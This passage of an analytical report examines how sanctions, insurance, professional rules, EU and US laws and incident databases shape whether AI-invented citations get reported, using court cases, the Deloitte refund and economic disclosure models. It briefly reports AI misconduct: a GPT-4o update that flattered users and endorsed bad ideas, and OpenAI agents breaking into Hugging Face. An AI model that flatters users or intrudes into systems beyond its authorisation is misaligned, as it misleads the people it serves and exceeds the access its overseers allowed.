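A Colorado lawyer was in almost the same position as the associate. According to Vaquill AI's summary of *People v. Crabill* (2023), he discovered the problem with his filing before a hearing, did not alert the court and then falsely blamed a legal intern. The state suspended him for a year and a day, with 90 days to serve and the rest replaced by probation. The lawyers in *Mata* received only a fine that same year. One case can't establish how courts generally treat knowing silence, and the lie about the intern made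 his case worse. But it does show that a lawyer who stays silent can be suspended when someone later establishes what the lawyer knew.

Public examples of lawyers disclosing AI errors before a court asks about them are hard to find. NWSidebar says the firm in *Green Building* promptly acknowledged two invented citations and took voluntary steps to put things right, but Law360's *Judge Won’t Award ‘Premature’ Attorney Fees, Wants Fake Cites Explained* reports that the judge had noticed the fake precedent and ordered the firm to explain it. The lawyer in *Kattom* said he had corrected the error as soon as he discovered it, but his detailed admission was a response to a court order.

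Some lawyers must have corrected filings unprompted. A judge who receives a short notice withdrawing one citation may accept it without writing a decision that mentions AI, and the case would never enter Charlotin's database. If that is the usual outcome, lawyers who confess early suffer very little. But lawyers mostly read about colleagues who lied and were punished, and may conclude that any admission leads to public humiliation. Researchers could test whether judges usually accept such notices by searching court dockets for corrections that mention AI and recording how the judges responded.

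Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer must correct a false statement of law or material fact they made to a court. Federal rules also cover lawyers who continue to rely on a filing. Under an official note quoted in Elrod, a lawyer's obligations still apply when they advocate a position after learning that it no longer has any merit. A lawyer who discovers a fake case in a brief and later argues from that brief therefore commits a second violation, without being able to claim ignorance.

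### Opposing lawyers who do not check

These examples depend on opponents looking for fake citations, but some don't. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court imposed a $10,000 sanction on a lawyer for invented citations and quotations. It also refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers appeared to have learned of the problem only from the court. The ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes this and several later cases. A Minnesota judge called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked an opponent's citations to nonexistent cases, but did not sanction him.

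In another California case, two former partners were arguing over their dog, and one partner's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The other partner's lawyer did not notice they were fake and later cited them in a proposed court order, which the trial judge adopted. The other partner appealed because the order relied on fake cases. The appeals court agreed that this was an error but held that he had forfeited the argument because his own lawyer had put the citations in front of the judge.

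Thomas Wilkinson, who sits on the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the journal that sanctioning lawyers whose own filings are accurate is "somewhat of a slippery slope". His objection has some force, because clients would pay for their lawyers to check the other side's citations, though neither they nor their lawyers made the mistake. Small firms would also find the extra checking harder to afford than large ones. But lawyers have always had to read the cases cited against them, and checking that a case exists takes very little time.

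Courts can reward lawyers who check their opponents' citations. In October 2026, a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Awards like this make false citations more likely to be caught without requiring the court to do all the checking. They also give a lawyer less time to report his own error, because an opponent who expects to be paid for finding a fake case will look for one as soon as the brief arrives.

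This kind of checking works less well if both sides have something to hide. Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, reports that a judge removed lawyers on both sides of a dispute. A lawyer who hasn't checked their own brief might hesitate to point out fake citations in someone else's.

### Have sanctions reduced the number of errors?

The number of American entries involving lawyers has risen every year, according to Vaquill AI:

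| Year | Entries involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to early October | 361 |

At that pace, 2026 would end with about 465 entries, or 2.2 times as many as 2025. Sanctions have not stopped the problem, even though penalties have risen. But the count doesn't show whether lawyers have become more or less careful. If lawyers filed three times as many AI-assisted briefs in 2026 as in 2025 and courts caught the same share of errors, the error rate per brief would have fallen by about a quarter. Courts have probably also become better at spotting fake citations and more willing to write about them, which would raise the count even if the number of errors stayed the same.

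The growth may be slowing, though the evidence is weak. Charlotin was adding two or three cases a day in September 2025 and five or six by December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Between May 17 and October 10, 2026, the database grew by 729 cases, or about five a day, even though lawyers' use of AI presumably kept growing. But Charlotin may have reached the limit of what one person can add. He told Bloomberg that keeping up the database was "starting to feel a bit too much".

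A sanction can deter only people who know about it and connect it with their own work. Pfefferkorn suspects that many lawyers never read the news stories about colleagues who were caught. Even being caught may not deter some lawyers. Five in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared in more than one case, and courts called out one of them in four cases within 30 days. Some lawyers may be so short of time that they take the risk anyway. If so, an automatic citation check before filing would help more than a larger fine.

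The courts' focus on candor could also make lawyers more honest when a judge questions them but no more careful in checking their briefs. To measure care separately, researchers could draw a random sample of briefs from each year and check every citation, much as the inspector general's reviewers did with hospital records. They could start with Florida, where UNC Law Library reports that the supreme court changed the rules in late May 2026 to require filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately. Comparing briefs from before and after the change with briefs from a state without such a rule would show whether the requirement led to fewer fake citations, including those that no judge or opponent noticed.

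## What stops a report between the user, the employer and the developer?

A fake case in a brief becomes public when a judge writes about it, but nobody publishes an order about a client memo. If an AI tool invents a source in an associate's memo, others learn of it only if people pass the news on. The associate can tell the partner, the partner can tell the firm's risk manager, and the firm can contact the company that built the tool, but the report can stop with any of them.

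A hypothetical example illustrates how quickly the number of reports falls. Suppose 1,000 associates at different firms each find a source made up by an AI tool in work they have already sent.

| Step | Share who take it | Reports left |
|---|---|---|
| The associate tells a partner | 20% | 200 |
| The partner tells the risk manager | 50% | 100 |
| The firm contacts the developer | 10% | 10 |
| The report includes the prompt, output and model version | 30% | 3 |

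If every associate spoke up, the developer would get 15 usable reports instead of 3. It would also get 15 if associates spoke up no more often than before but half of the firms contacted the developer, rather than a tenth.

### Why a firm might keep the error to itself

The partner may worry that the client will leave or refuse to pay. A written record of the error adds a legal risk, because each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that this is a large part of why companies don't share AI incidents. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, and had hoped that companies would contribute to it. But a person who sues for damages has to show harm, and an honest, detailed account of what went wrong could help them do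 so.

McGregor was writing mainly about technology companies, but a law or consulting firm has the same problem. Suppose a firm's log lists 20 sources that one tool invented. A client harmed by the 21st could use the log to argue that the firm knew the tool was unreliable and let staff keep using it. A firm without a log can say it didn't know, although a court may decide that it should have known.

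McGregor recommends that a company's own lawyers review incidents and turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. Law firms can already do something similar, because several American courts have let a firm's lawyers consult the firm's own counsel in confidence about a mistake, even when the client affected is still a client. This protects the conversation but not the underlying facts, so the client could still obtain the memo and perhaps the prompt. The firm may lose the protection if it sends its confidential analysis to a software company, which makes the findings harder to pass on.

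Companies also collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints. A user who files a help-desk ticket because the tool cited a nonexistent source admits much less than one who adds an entry to a log of harms. The ticket could also reach the developer without the partner having to decide anything. But the user probably won't mention that the source went into a client's memo, so the developer may treat a serious failure as a minor one.

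### What the firm's insurer needs to know

In the United States, professional liability insurance usually covers claims that clients make during the policy period, even if the mistake happened earlier. Many policies also let the firm notify the insurer of a mistake that might lead to a claim, and will then normally cover that claim if it arrives later. If the firm knows about the mistake and leaves it off its next application, the insurer may refuse to pay. The partner therefore has a good reason to report the error early, at least to the insurer.

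Other common clauses discourage openness with the client by barring the firm from admitting liability or offering money without the insurer's consent. A partner may therefore have to call the insurer before calling the client. These clauses don't release a lawyer from a professional duty to inform the client, but they might lead the partner to say that a source was wrong without saying that the firm was at fault. Many of the doctors in the disclosure surveys made a similar choice.

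Some insurers have also tried to exclude claims involving AI. In 2025, the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a clause for several types of policy, including professional liability, that excludes claims based on "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A firm with such a clause could lose its coverage by explaining the error accurately. It could also lose coverage by lying to the insurer, but a partner might choose not to ask an associate where a source came from. It isn't clear how many firms have a clause this broad, but even a few would matter if other firms heard about a rejected claim.

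An insurer is well placed to spot a recurring fault. If it covers thousands of firms, it might receive 30 notices about one tool before any single firm has seen the problem twice. It would also benefit from fewer errors, and could warn its customers or the developer without naming anyone. But it would have to ask firms which tool they used, and they would have to believe that the answer wouldn't affect their coverage.

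### What a lawyer must tell the client

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 481 (2018) concludes that a lawyer must tell a current client about a material error the lawyer has made. An error is material if a disinterested lawyer would conclude that it is reasonably likely to harm the client, or that it would reasonably lead the client to consider ending the relationship even without any harm. The invented source in the associate's memo supported the main conclusion, so it would very likely count as a material error if the associate worked at a law firm.

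The opinion does not extend this duty to former clients. If the firm searched last year's memos for the same fault and found ten more errors, six of them in work for former clients, it would have to disclose only the material errors among the other four. The firm therefore has somewhat less to fear from a search, but six people are left relying on faulty advice.

Under Formal Opinion 512, a 2024 opinion on generative AI, lawyers must tell clients about their use of AI if the clients ask. In some situations they must raise it themselves, for instance when the AI's output will influence a significant decision in the case. A partner might satisfy Opinion 481 by telling the client that the source doesn't exist and sending a corrected memo. The client would probably then ask how this happened, and the partner would have to mention the AI.

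Both opinions are advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules. Neither opinion requires the lawyer to tell the developer, other firms or a public database. Management consultants have no equivalent code, so their duty to tell the client depends mostly on the contract and the firm's policy.

### The Deloitte refund

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte Australia about A$440,000 to review the system that automatically penalizes welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025, and the report did not mention generative AI.

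Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney who studies health and welfare law, read the report and noticed that it credited one of his colleagues with a book he had never heard of. The book didn't exist. He found other false references, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The *Australian Financial Review* reported the problem in August.

In early October, the department replaced the report with a corrected version, in which Deloitte disclosed that it had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, running on Microsoft's Azure service. Deloitte agreed to repay the final installment of its fee. It confirmed that some references were wrong but did not publicly blame AI for them. It maintained that the corrections didn't affect the findings or recommendations.

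The public learned that Deloitte had used AI roughly three months after the report came out, and only after an outsider had found the errors. Nobody outside Deloitte can tell whether an employee had noticed the errors earlier. An employee who had would have been in the associate's position, but would also have known that the government was about to publish the work.

Rudge also pointed out that the new version often replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which to Rudge suggested that the original claims had not been based on any particular source. If so, the corrected references show that the claims can be defended but not how Deloitte arrived at them. A client who receives the associate's "updated version" would also be unable to tell from it how the original claims were reached.

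The disclosure named a model, which most court orders don't do. But it left out the prompts and the original output, so an OpenAI engineer who read it would have learned very little about the fault.

News of the refund doesn't seem to have led firms elsewhere to disclose similar errors. In November 2025, journalists in Newfoundland and Labrador revealed false citations in a health staffing report that Deloitte's Canadian firm had written for the provincial government. The province had released that report in May, before the Australian report came out. The Canadian firm may have been checking its old work by the time the journalists made the errors public.

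### A protected channel for hospitals

American hospitals have a legal protection that consulting firms lack. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send reports of errors to a patient safety organization, an outside body that collects and analyzes them. The reports are then confidential, and a patient who sues generally can't obtain them or use them as evidence. The law also forbids hospitals from punishing an employee who makes such a report in good faith.

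The protection covers the report and the analysis but not the patient's medical record. The patient can still learn what happened from the record, and a lawyer can still question the staff, but the patient can't get the nurse's frank explanation of why it happened. If a similar law covered professional firms, the client would still have the memo with its invented source and could still sue, while the associate could describe the failure without giving the client evidence to use in court.

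In 2017, Florida's supreme court ruled that hospitals could not use the federal law to withhold records of harmful incidents that patients have a right to see under the state's constitution, so hospitals can't be sure that every document they send will stay confidential. Even with the law's protection, reporting is incomplete. The federal inspector general's second study found that hospitals still missed about half of the harm in 2018, more than a decade after Congress passed the law. Staff often hadn't recognized it as harm, a problem that legal protection for reports can't fix.

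In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, applied this model to AI. Its guidance, written with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, encourages hospitals to report AI-related safety events voluntarily and confidentially to independent bodies such as patient safety organizations. Other hospitals could then learn about a fault without learning where it occurred. The guidance isn't binding, and hospitals can report an AI error only if their staff recognize it. Pennsylvania's database contains very few reports that blame AI, even though hospitals there must report.

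Confidentiality could also stop a report from reaching the developer. The 2005 law lets a hospital share a protected report with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the manufacturer if it concerns a product that the FDA regulates. Many AI scribes are not regulated as medical devices, so the hospital would need another way to tell their developers about an error, such as removing details that identify patients and staff from the report. It could also file an ordinary support ticket before it starts a protected investigation.

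### What regulators require

Several laws now require reports about AI, but lawmakers have mostly written them with deaths, discrimination and catastrophes in mind.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Recipient and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | The developer first, then others including the authorities; immediately |
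| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities or the EU's AI Office; 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest cases |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services; 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | The state's Department of Financial Services; 72 hours |
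| US medical-device rules | Manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred | The FDA; usually 30 days |
| US medical-device rules | Hospitals and similar facilities | Deaths and serious injuries | The manufacturer, and for deaths also the FDA; 10 working days |

The EU's rules come closest to linking the employer to the developer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an employer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform the "provider", the Act's term for the developer. The employer must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 73* then requires the developer to report to the authorities, investigate and correct the problem. The developer must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might affect later analysis of the cause, so an investigator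 should be able to examine the fault before an update removes it.

These duties cover only high-risk systems. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples, along with AI in products such as medical devices. The incident must also be serious, which Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) summarizes as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If an AI tool rejected job applicants because of their ethnicity, that could well qualify. If a general assistant invented a source for a business memo, that would not, because drafting memos isn't a high-risk use.

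The start dates don't match either. According to the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, Article 73 applies from August 2, 2026. But that July the EU delayed both Article 26 and the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Under the amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Developers must therefore already report incidents in high-risk systems, although the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply yet. Article 73 will probably lead to few reports until they do. The authorities may not be ready for more, since only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated theirs by June 2026, according to Forkast.

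Some reports will go to the AI Office, a central EU body. Under the same amending law, a company that builds both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it will usually report there. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, as the European Commission (2025) notes in its draft guidance on Article 73. The office could compare failures across countries, but it too would see only the serious ones.

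California's law is narrower still, and an invented source would fall well outside it. A critical safety incident includes harm from a catastrophic risk, or a loss of control over a frontier model that kills or injures someone (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). A California State Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law didn't even cover a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

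Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents in California, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. The state will publish a summary of these reports from 2027, but Johnson (2025) reports that it will be anonymized, so other users won't find out which models were involved. Anonymity may encourage developers to be frank with the state, but it also means a hospital couldn't use the summary to compare two AI tools.

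New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* contrasts its 72-hour reporting deadline with California's 15 days. The shorter deadline should bring news of a disaster sooner, but it doesn't require anyone else to report. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the law does not regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class. Illinois has also passed a frontier-AI law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

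The medical-device rules are older and cover more everyday work. A hospital must report a serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to, including through a user's mistake. If an AI tool for reading scans missed a brain bleed and the radiologist agreed with it, the hospital might have to tell the manufacturer. But hospitals don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, and doctors' private offices don't have to report at all. The rules also don't cover an AI scribe that isn't a medical device, even if its mistake injures someone.

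None of these laws would require anyone to report the associate's memo. Even where a law applies, an organization can only report an incident it knows about. If a recruiter notices that an AI tool has wrongly rejected a group of applicants and tells nobody, the employer has nothing to send to the developer, and the deadlines have no effect. The Act obliges the employer to report, but the recruiter, like the associate, still has to choose whether to tell anyone.

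McGregor describes a bill in the US Congress, H.R. 9333, that would define a much wider range of events, including vulnerabilities, failures and adverse events, and create a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary measures. McGregor suggests that governments begin with security incidents, because they already have systems for sharing software vulnerabilities and companies are used to them. That seems realistic, but it would leave invented sources until later. A security database would cover a nonexistent software package whose name an attacker has registered, but not a nonexistent court case.

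### How public databases find their cases

With so few mandatory reports, researchers depend heavily on public databases. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found only two that tried to capture all publicly known harms from AI. Both rely on members of the public to submit media reports, which editors review, so an error that no journalist or court has written about is unlikely to get in. By September 2023, the AI Incident Database held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents, about five per incident.

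The AI Incident Database's entry on *Fletcher*, the case of the lawyer who blamed public copies of court opinions, gives the AI system only as "Large language models" and the developer only as "Large language model developers". An automatic classification lists the main cause as human. The entry, *Incident 1453* (2026), draws on four articles from news and legal websites. It dates the error to early September 2025, the court's order to explain it to December and the fine to February 2026. An editor created the entry on April 18, more than seven months after the error.

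The judges focused on what the lawyer had done, so the journalists did too. The entry fairly summarizes what the journalists wrote, but an engineer could not learn from it which product invents quotations. An engineer who filtered the database for incidents caused mainly by AI would not find the entry at all.

A database's sources also determine which professions appear careless. A database built from court orders and news will contain many lawyers, even if accountants and engineers, who send much of their work to clients who don't check it, make just as many mistakes. It will also contain far more invented citations than errors of judgment.

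In Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026), the lawyer Oliver Roberts points out that the American judiciary has no central record of sanctions over AI. He wants Congress to require one, as it already does for some sanctions in bankruptcy cases. Counts of sanctions would then no longer depend on what one researcher or newspaper happens to notice, but they would still miss lawyers who corrected an error and received no sanction.

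The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles, so the monitor shares the bias toward events that make the news. The OECD also has a common reporting framework, which is a standard list of questions about an incident, such as what happened, who suffered harm and which system was involved. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the EU wants its own incident monitoring to match this framework where possible. Dixon and Frase found that the two public databases classified harms too differently for researchers to compare them easily. A shared format would help with that, but it can't supply the missing reports.

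The AI Incident Database does allow for less newsworthy errors. If an incident has the same causes, harms and AI system as one already listed, a user can submit it as a "variant" even if no outside source has reported it. The associate could in principle submit the invented source as a variant of an existing entry. But the *Fletcher* entry doesn't identify the AI system, so the associate couldn't tell whether it was the one they had used.

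Dixon and Frase recommend combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, because each misses cases that the others might catch. They also suggest collecting some technical data automatically.

### What a developer can do with a report

If the firm does contact the developer, the developer will need much more information than "Your tool made up a source" to investigate, because it already knows that language models do this.

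| Detail | Why the developer needs it |
|---|---|
| Product, model version and date | The company may have changed the model since |
| Prompt, attached documents and settings | The fault may appear only in that combination |
| Complete, unedited output | It shows whether the tool gave a warning and whether the user introduced the mistake |
| Purpose of the work | An invented source matters more in legal advice than in a brainstorm |
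| How the user found the error | An engineer can repeat the check and rule out a source that is real but obscure |

Even with all of this, the engineer may not see the same invented source again, because the fakes mostly change from one attempt to the next. The engineer can instead run the prompt 100 times and count how often the model invents any source. The developer can then repeat the test on the next version. A drop from 30 runs with an invented source to 5 would suggest an improvement, though perhaps only on prompts like this one.

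The report may also go to the wrong company. Many professional tools combine a model from one developer with search software and instructions from another. The invented source might be due to the model alone, or to the model being instructed to answer even when the search returned nothing. The associate sees only the product's name, so the report goes to its seller. The seller might fix its instructions and never tell the model's developer, or forward the complaint without the details needed to reproduce the error.

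Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle. The associate's prompt probably contains facts about the client. Opinion 512 warns lawyers to get a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into AI tools that learn from what users enter, and says that a standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. Sending the same information to a developer's support staff raises much the same concern. The partner would have to ask the client for permission to share it with the company whose tool made the error, and many partners would rather not report the error.

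Developers often can't look up the conversation. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps no prompts or outputs, so the firm may hold the only copy. Those agreements protect clients, so a firm would be foolish to give them up just to make bug reports easier. The associate could instead rewrite the prompt with invented names and facts, check that the tool still produces false sources, and send that version. This takes perhaps half an hour, and it won't work if the fault depends on details the associate removed.

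Some evidence suggests that user reports lead to changes. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that caused the model to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The update had done well in the company's tests, but users complained publicly, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after its release. OpenAI later wrote that it had trained the updated model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have contributed to the flattery.

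The complaints helped OpenAI catch a fault that the ratings may have helped cause. A rating records whether a user liked an answer, often before the user has checked it. The associate might well have given the memo a thumbs-up on the evening it went out. A developer that trained its model on such ratings could reward convincing fabrications. A correction the next morning would be far more useful to the developer, if the tool still let the associate attach it to the original answer.

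Anthropic had a similar experience in August and September 2025, when some users complained that its Claude models were giving worse answers. At first the company couldn't tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. As the complaints increased, it investigated and found three separate bugs in the systems that run the models. Its own tests had not clearly shown the problem. Anthropic said its privacy controls had also made the bugs harder to find, because they limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback.

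In both cases, many people noticed a fault at about the same time and could complain without embarrassment, because nobody had to admit to misleading a client. The bugs at Anthropic were also in the surrounding systems rather than in what the models had learned, so they were probably easier to fix than a tendency to invent sources. These examples show that developers respond to a large volume of complaints, but they are weaker evidence that a developer would act on one careful report from a law firm.

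A developer may have much the same reason as the firm to avoid keeping a log of such reports. McGregor points to a March 2026 verdict in which a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. If courts treat AI tools as products that can be defective, a file of detailed complaints from lawyers could help show that the developer knew about the defect.

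With enough reports, though, a developer could do more than repair individual prompts. It could sort 500 reports of invented sources by subject and find that the tool fails unusually often on, say, building regulations. It could then make the tool search a database before answering such questions, train it to say when it finds nothing, or warn users in that field. The developer could also turn the reports into a test that gives credit for answering "I don't know". At the rate in the earlier example, where 1,000 hidden errors produced 3 usable reports, collecting 500 would take about 167,000 hidden errors.

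## Which sanction regime brings AI failures to light fastest?

A developer can repair a recurring fault sooner if people report it within days of finding it. But reporting programs mostly publish how many reports they receive, and no published study appears to have compared how long people take to report an error under different sanctions. Most of the speed ratings below are therefore inferences from what the associate stands to lose under each sanction, economic models and other fields. "E" marks a rating with some direct evidence, and "I" marks an inference.

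| Regime | Speed | Completeness | Truthfulness | Effect on care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform punishment, however the error comes to light | Slow (I) | Low (E) | Low (I) | Encourages checking (I) |
| Heavier punishment for concealment | Moderate (I) | Low, because it favors quiet corrections (I) | Mixed (I) | Little change (I) |
| Discount for self-reports, with no deadline | Slow until people fear discovery (E) | Moderate, and best for errors likely to surface anyway (I) | Moderate (I) | Somewhat worse (E) |
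| Immunity with a deadline | Fast (I) | High for minor errors (E) | Fairly high (I) | Worse, unless self-reporters pay something (I) |
| Mandatory confidential reporting without punishment | Fast if the deadline is short (I) | Highest (E) | High when someone asks directly (E) | Unclear (E) |
| Rewards for reports | Fast if only the first report earns one (I) | High, with many useless reports (E) | Low without checks (I) | Worse if people can profit from their own errors (I) |

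The evidence comes from pilots, taxpayers, students and others, and none of it concerns errors made by AI. Mandatory confidential reporting is rated highest for completeness mainly because of Denmark, where several rules changed at once. A legal duty on its own may achieve much less. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled studies of health professionals and found that about 45% had encountered a harmful event involving a medical device, but only about 17% had ever reported one.

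In the experiment by Friesen and Gangadharan, people reported twice as many accidents when they had to answer a direct question. The difference came largely from participants who had earlier taken more coins than they had earned. They reported 5% of their accidents when reporting was voluntary and 18% when it was compulsory. Among the honest participants, the increase from 13% to 21% could have been due to chance. Routine questions may therefore increase reporting most among the people least likely to report voluntarily.

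Heavier punishment for concealment can discourage partial honesty. *Greenwash* models a company that publicizes its environmental successes but not its failures, and an activist who may audit and penalize it for doing so. More pressure from the activist stops some companies from giving a misleading picture but leads others to disclose less. A firm that punished associates for admitting an error without mentioning AI's role could get a similar result. Some associates would mention the AI, but others would stop admitting the error, which would leave their clients worse off.

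### Deadlines and the value of waiting

Suppose the firm offers immunity and keeps the reporter's name confidential, so that the associate loses 1 by reporting. If immunity never expires and a warning, such as the client asking for a copy of the source, always precedes discovery, the associate can wait for the warning and report then. The chance of a warning is 20%, so the expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. This is less than 1, so the associate waits. If the deadline for immunity has passed by the time the warning comes, the expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × 10 = 2. This is more than 1, so the associate reports before the deadline.

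Warnings are less reliable in practice. If a warning precedes discovery in a share *w* of cases, the expected loss from waiting under open-ended immunity is 2 − 1.8*w*. This is less than 1 only when *w* is above about 56%, so open-ended immunity mainly delays reports from people who can expect a warning.

Tax evaders often get notice that they are more likely to be caught. *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes* (Langenmayr, 2015) models people who hide money offshore and can later confess in return for a lower fine. In the model, they confess only if they learn that the risk of detection has risen. The paper's real-world example is Germany, which began buying leaked bank data on a large scale in 2010. The media covered this widely, so evaders who read the news and had little reason to confess before now had a good one.

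Disclosure programs for tax evaders usually exclude anyone already under investigation. A firm could similarly end immunity as soon as anyone questions the memo. The associate could then no longer wait for a warning and still receive immunity, but might keep putting off an unpleasant conversation, because each day's delay adds only about 0.0025 to the expected loss if the 20% risk is spread evenly over two years. A deadline would give the associate a reason to disclose sooner.

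People also have to believe the deadline. The US Internal Revenue Service opened a disclosure program for offshore accounts in March 2009 and closed it that October, after about 15,000 taxpayers came forward. It opened another in 2011, which attracted about 18,000, and a permanent one in 2012. Langenmayr suggests that the first program led people to expect more chances later. The agency charged latecomers more, though, raising the penalty on their foreign assets from 20% to 25% and then 27.5%.

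Choosing when the reporting period starts is harder. Suppose the associate has 10 days to report, as American pilots do. If the 10 days began when the memo went out, an associate who found the invented source on day 11 would have no immunity and would probably keep quiet. If they began when the associate found the error, only the associate would know the date. A firm could accept the associate's word unless there was evidence against it, such as an email discussing the problem a month before the date the associate gave.

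A discount that shrinks over time avoids a sudden cutoff. In *Inducing Environmental Disclosures*, Wang, Sun and de Véricourt (2016) model a regulator that wants a company to report accidental pollution. In the best policy they find, the regulator inspects on a schedule and offers a reward for disclosure, which may be a lower fine. The reward falls until the next inspection, then returns to its highest level. Sun explains in ESMT Berlin's *How to make firms disclose environmental violations* (2018) that even a short delay benefits a company by postponing the penalty, so the reward should fall at a rate that reflects this benefit.

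The associate gains very little from a day's delay, so a small daily reduction in the discount might be enough to prevent procrastination. But it would not stop an associate from waiting if they were sure to get a warning before the error was discovered. With a 20% chance of discovery, waiting is the better choice until the penalty for a late report exceeds 5. A firm would therefore need both a shrinking discount and a rule that ends leniency when someone asks about the memo. It should also be careful about restoring the full discount after each audit, because if the audit covered only some memos, an associate whose memo was not checked could still get the full discount afterward.

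### What leniency costs in care

Immunity halves the associate's expected loss from an error, from 2 to 1, which weakens the reason to check. Open-ended immunity with reliable warnings lowers the expected loss to 0.2, which leaves very little reason to check. A penalty of 0.9 for self-reporters would bring the loss back up to 1.9 and still leave the associate better off reporting than staying silent.

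An associate who quietly corrects the error loses only 1.5 on average, including 0.5 for the effort. A charge of 0.9 would make quiet correction the option with the smallest loss, so the firm could charge no more than 0.5.

Wang, de Véricourt and Sun (2024) find a similar limit in *Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities*, which models a supplier that can pay to hide a problem from its customer. If the supplier discloses the problem, the customer never asks it to bear more than hiding the problem would have cost, and pays part of the repair bill. They mention the jeans company Levi's, which drops suppliers that conceal a problem and works with those that disclose one.

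A firm can raise the limit by making quiet corrections easier to detect, for instance by having its document system flag any source that changed between two versions of a memo. If a quiet correction no longer reduced the chance of discovery, it would cost 2.5, and the firm could again charge 0.9 for a self-report.

Some evidence suggests that leniency makes people behave worse. To test the effect of the 2009 American tax program, Langenmayr compared US residents' deposits in places such as the Cayman Islands and Bermuda with those of a weighted mix of residents of other countries, chosen to match the American trend before the program. The comparison indicated that the program increased tax evasion. Deposits are an imperfect measure of evasion, because some belong to companies and some owners may pay their taxes. The result also may not apply to skipped checks of AI work, because tax evaders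 plan ahead, while an associate who skips a check late at night is probably not thinking about the firm's immunity policy.

Even so, leniency can be worthwhile if it saves enough work. Langenmayr surveyed German tax authorities, and about 60% of those who replied said that a confession greatly reduced the work of assessing the tax. Two-thirds of those who gave a figure said it saved more than 80% of the time. A self-report that included the prompt and output could save a firm similar effort. *Do tax evaders really blow the whistle on themselves?* (World Economic Forum, 2015), which summarizes this research, recommends that governments expecting detection to become more likely consider higher fines for people who confess. A firm about to introduce automatic citation checks could therefore raise its penalty for self-reported errors without losing reports.

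Evidence from road accidents is more encouraging. Drivers without a license are much more likely to flee a fatal crash, partly because staying would reveal that they have none. In *How Does Granting Driving Privileges to Undocumented Migrants Affect Traffic Fatalities?*, Amuedo-Dorantes and Dziadula (2023) used records of fatal accidents from 1990 to 2019 to compare four states that began to let undocumented migrants get licenses with Arizona and Texas, which did not. The share of fatalities that were hit-and-runs fell by 20% to more than 50%, depending on the method. The overall rate of traffic deaths did not change significantly.

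*Providing driver's licenses to unauthorized immigrants in California improves traffic safety* (Lueders et al., 2017) also found fewer hit-and-runs and no discernible change in the number of accidents. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Should States Give Driver's Licenses to Unauthorized Residents?*, California's licensing law prevented about 4,000 hit-and-runs in 2015.

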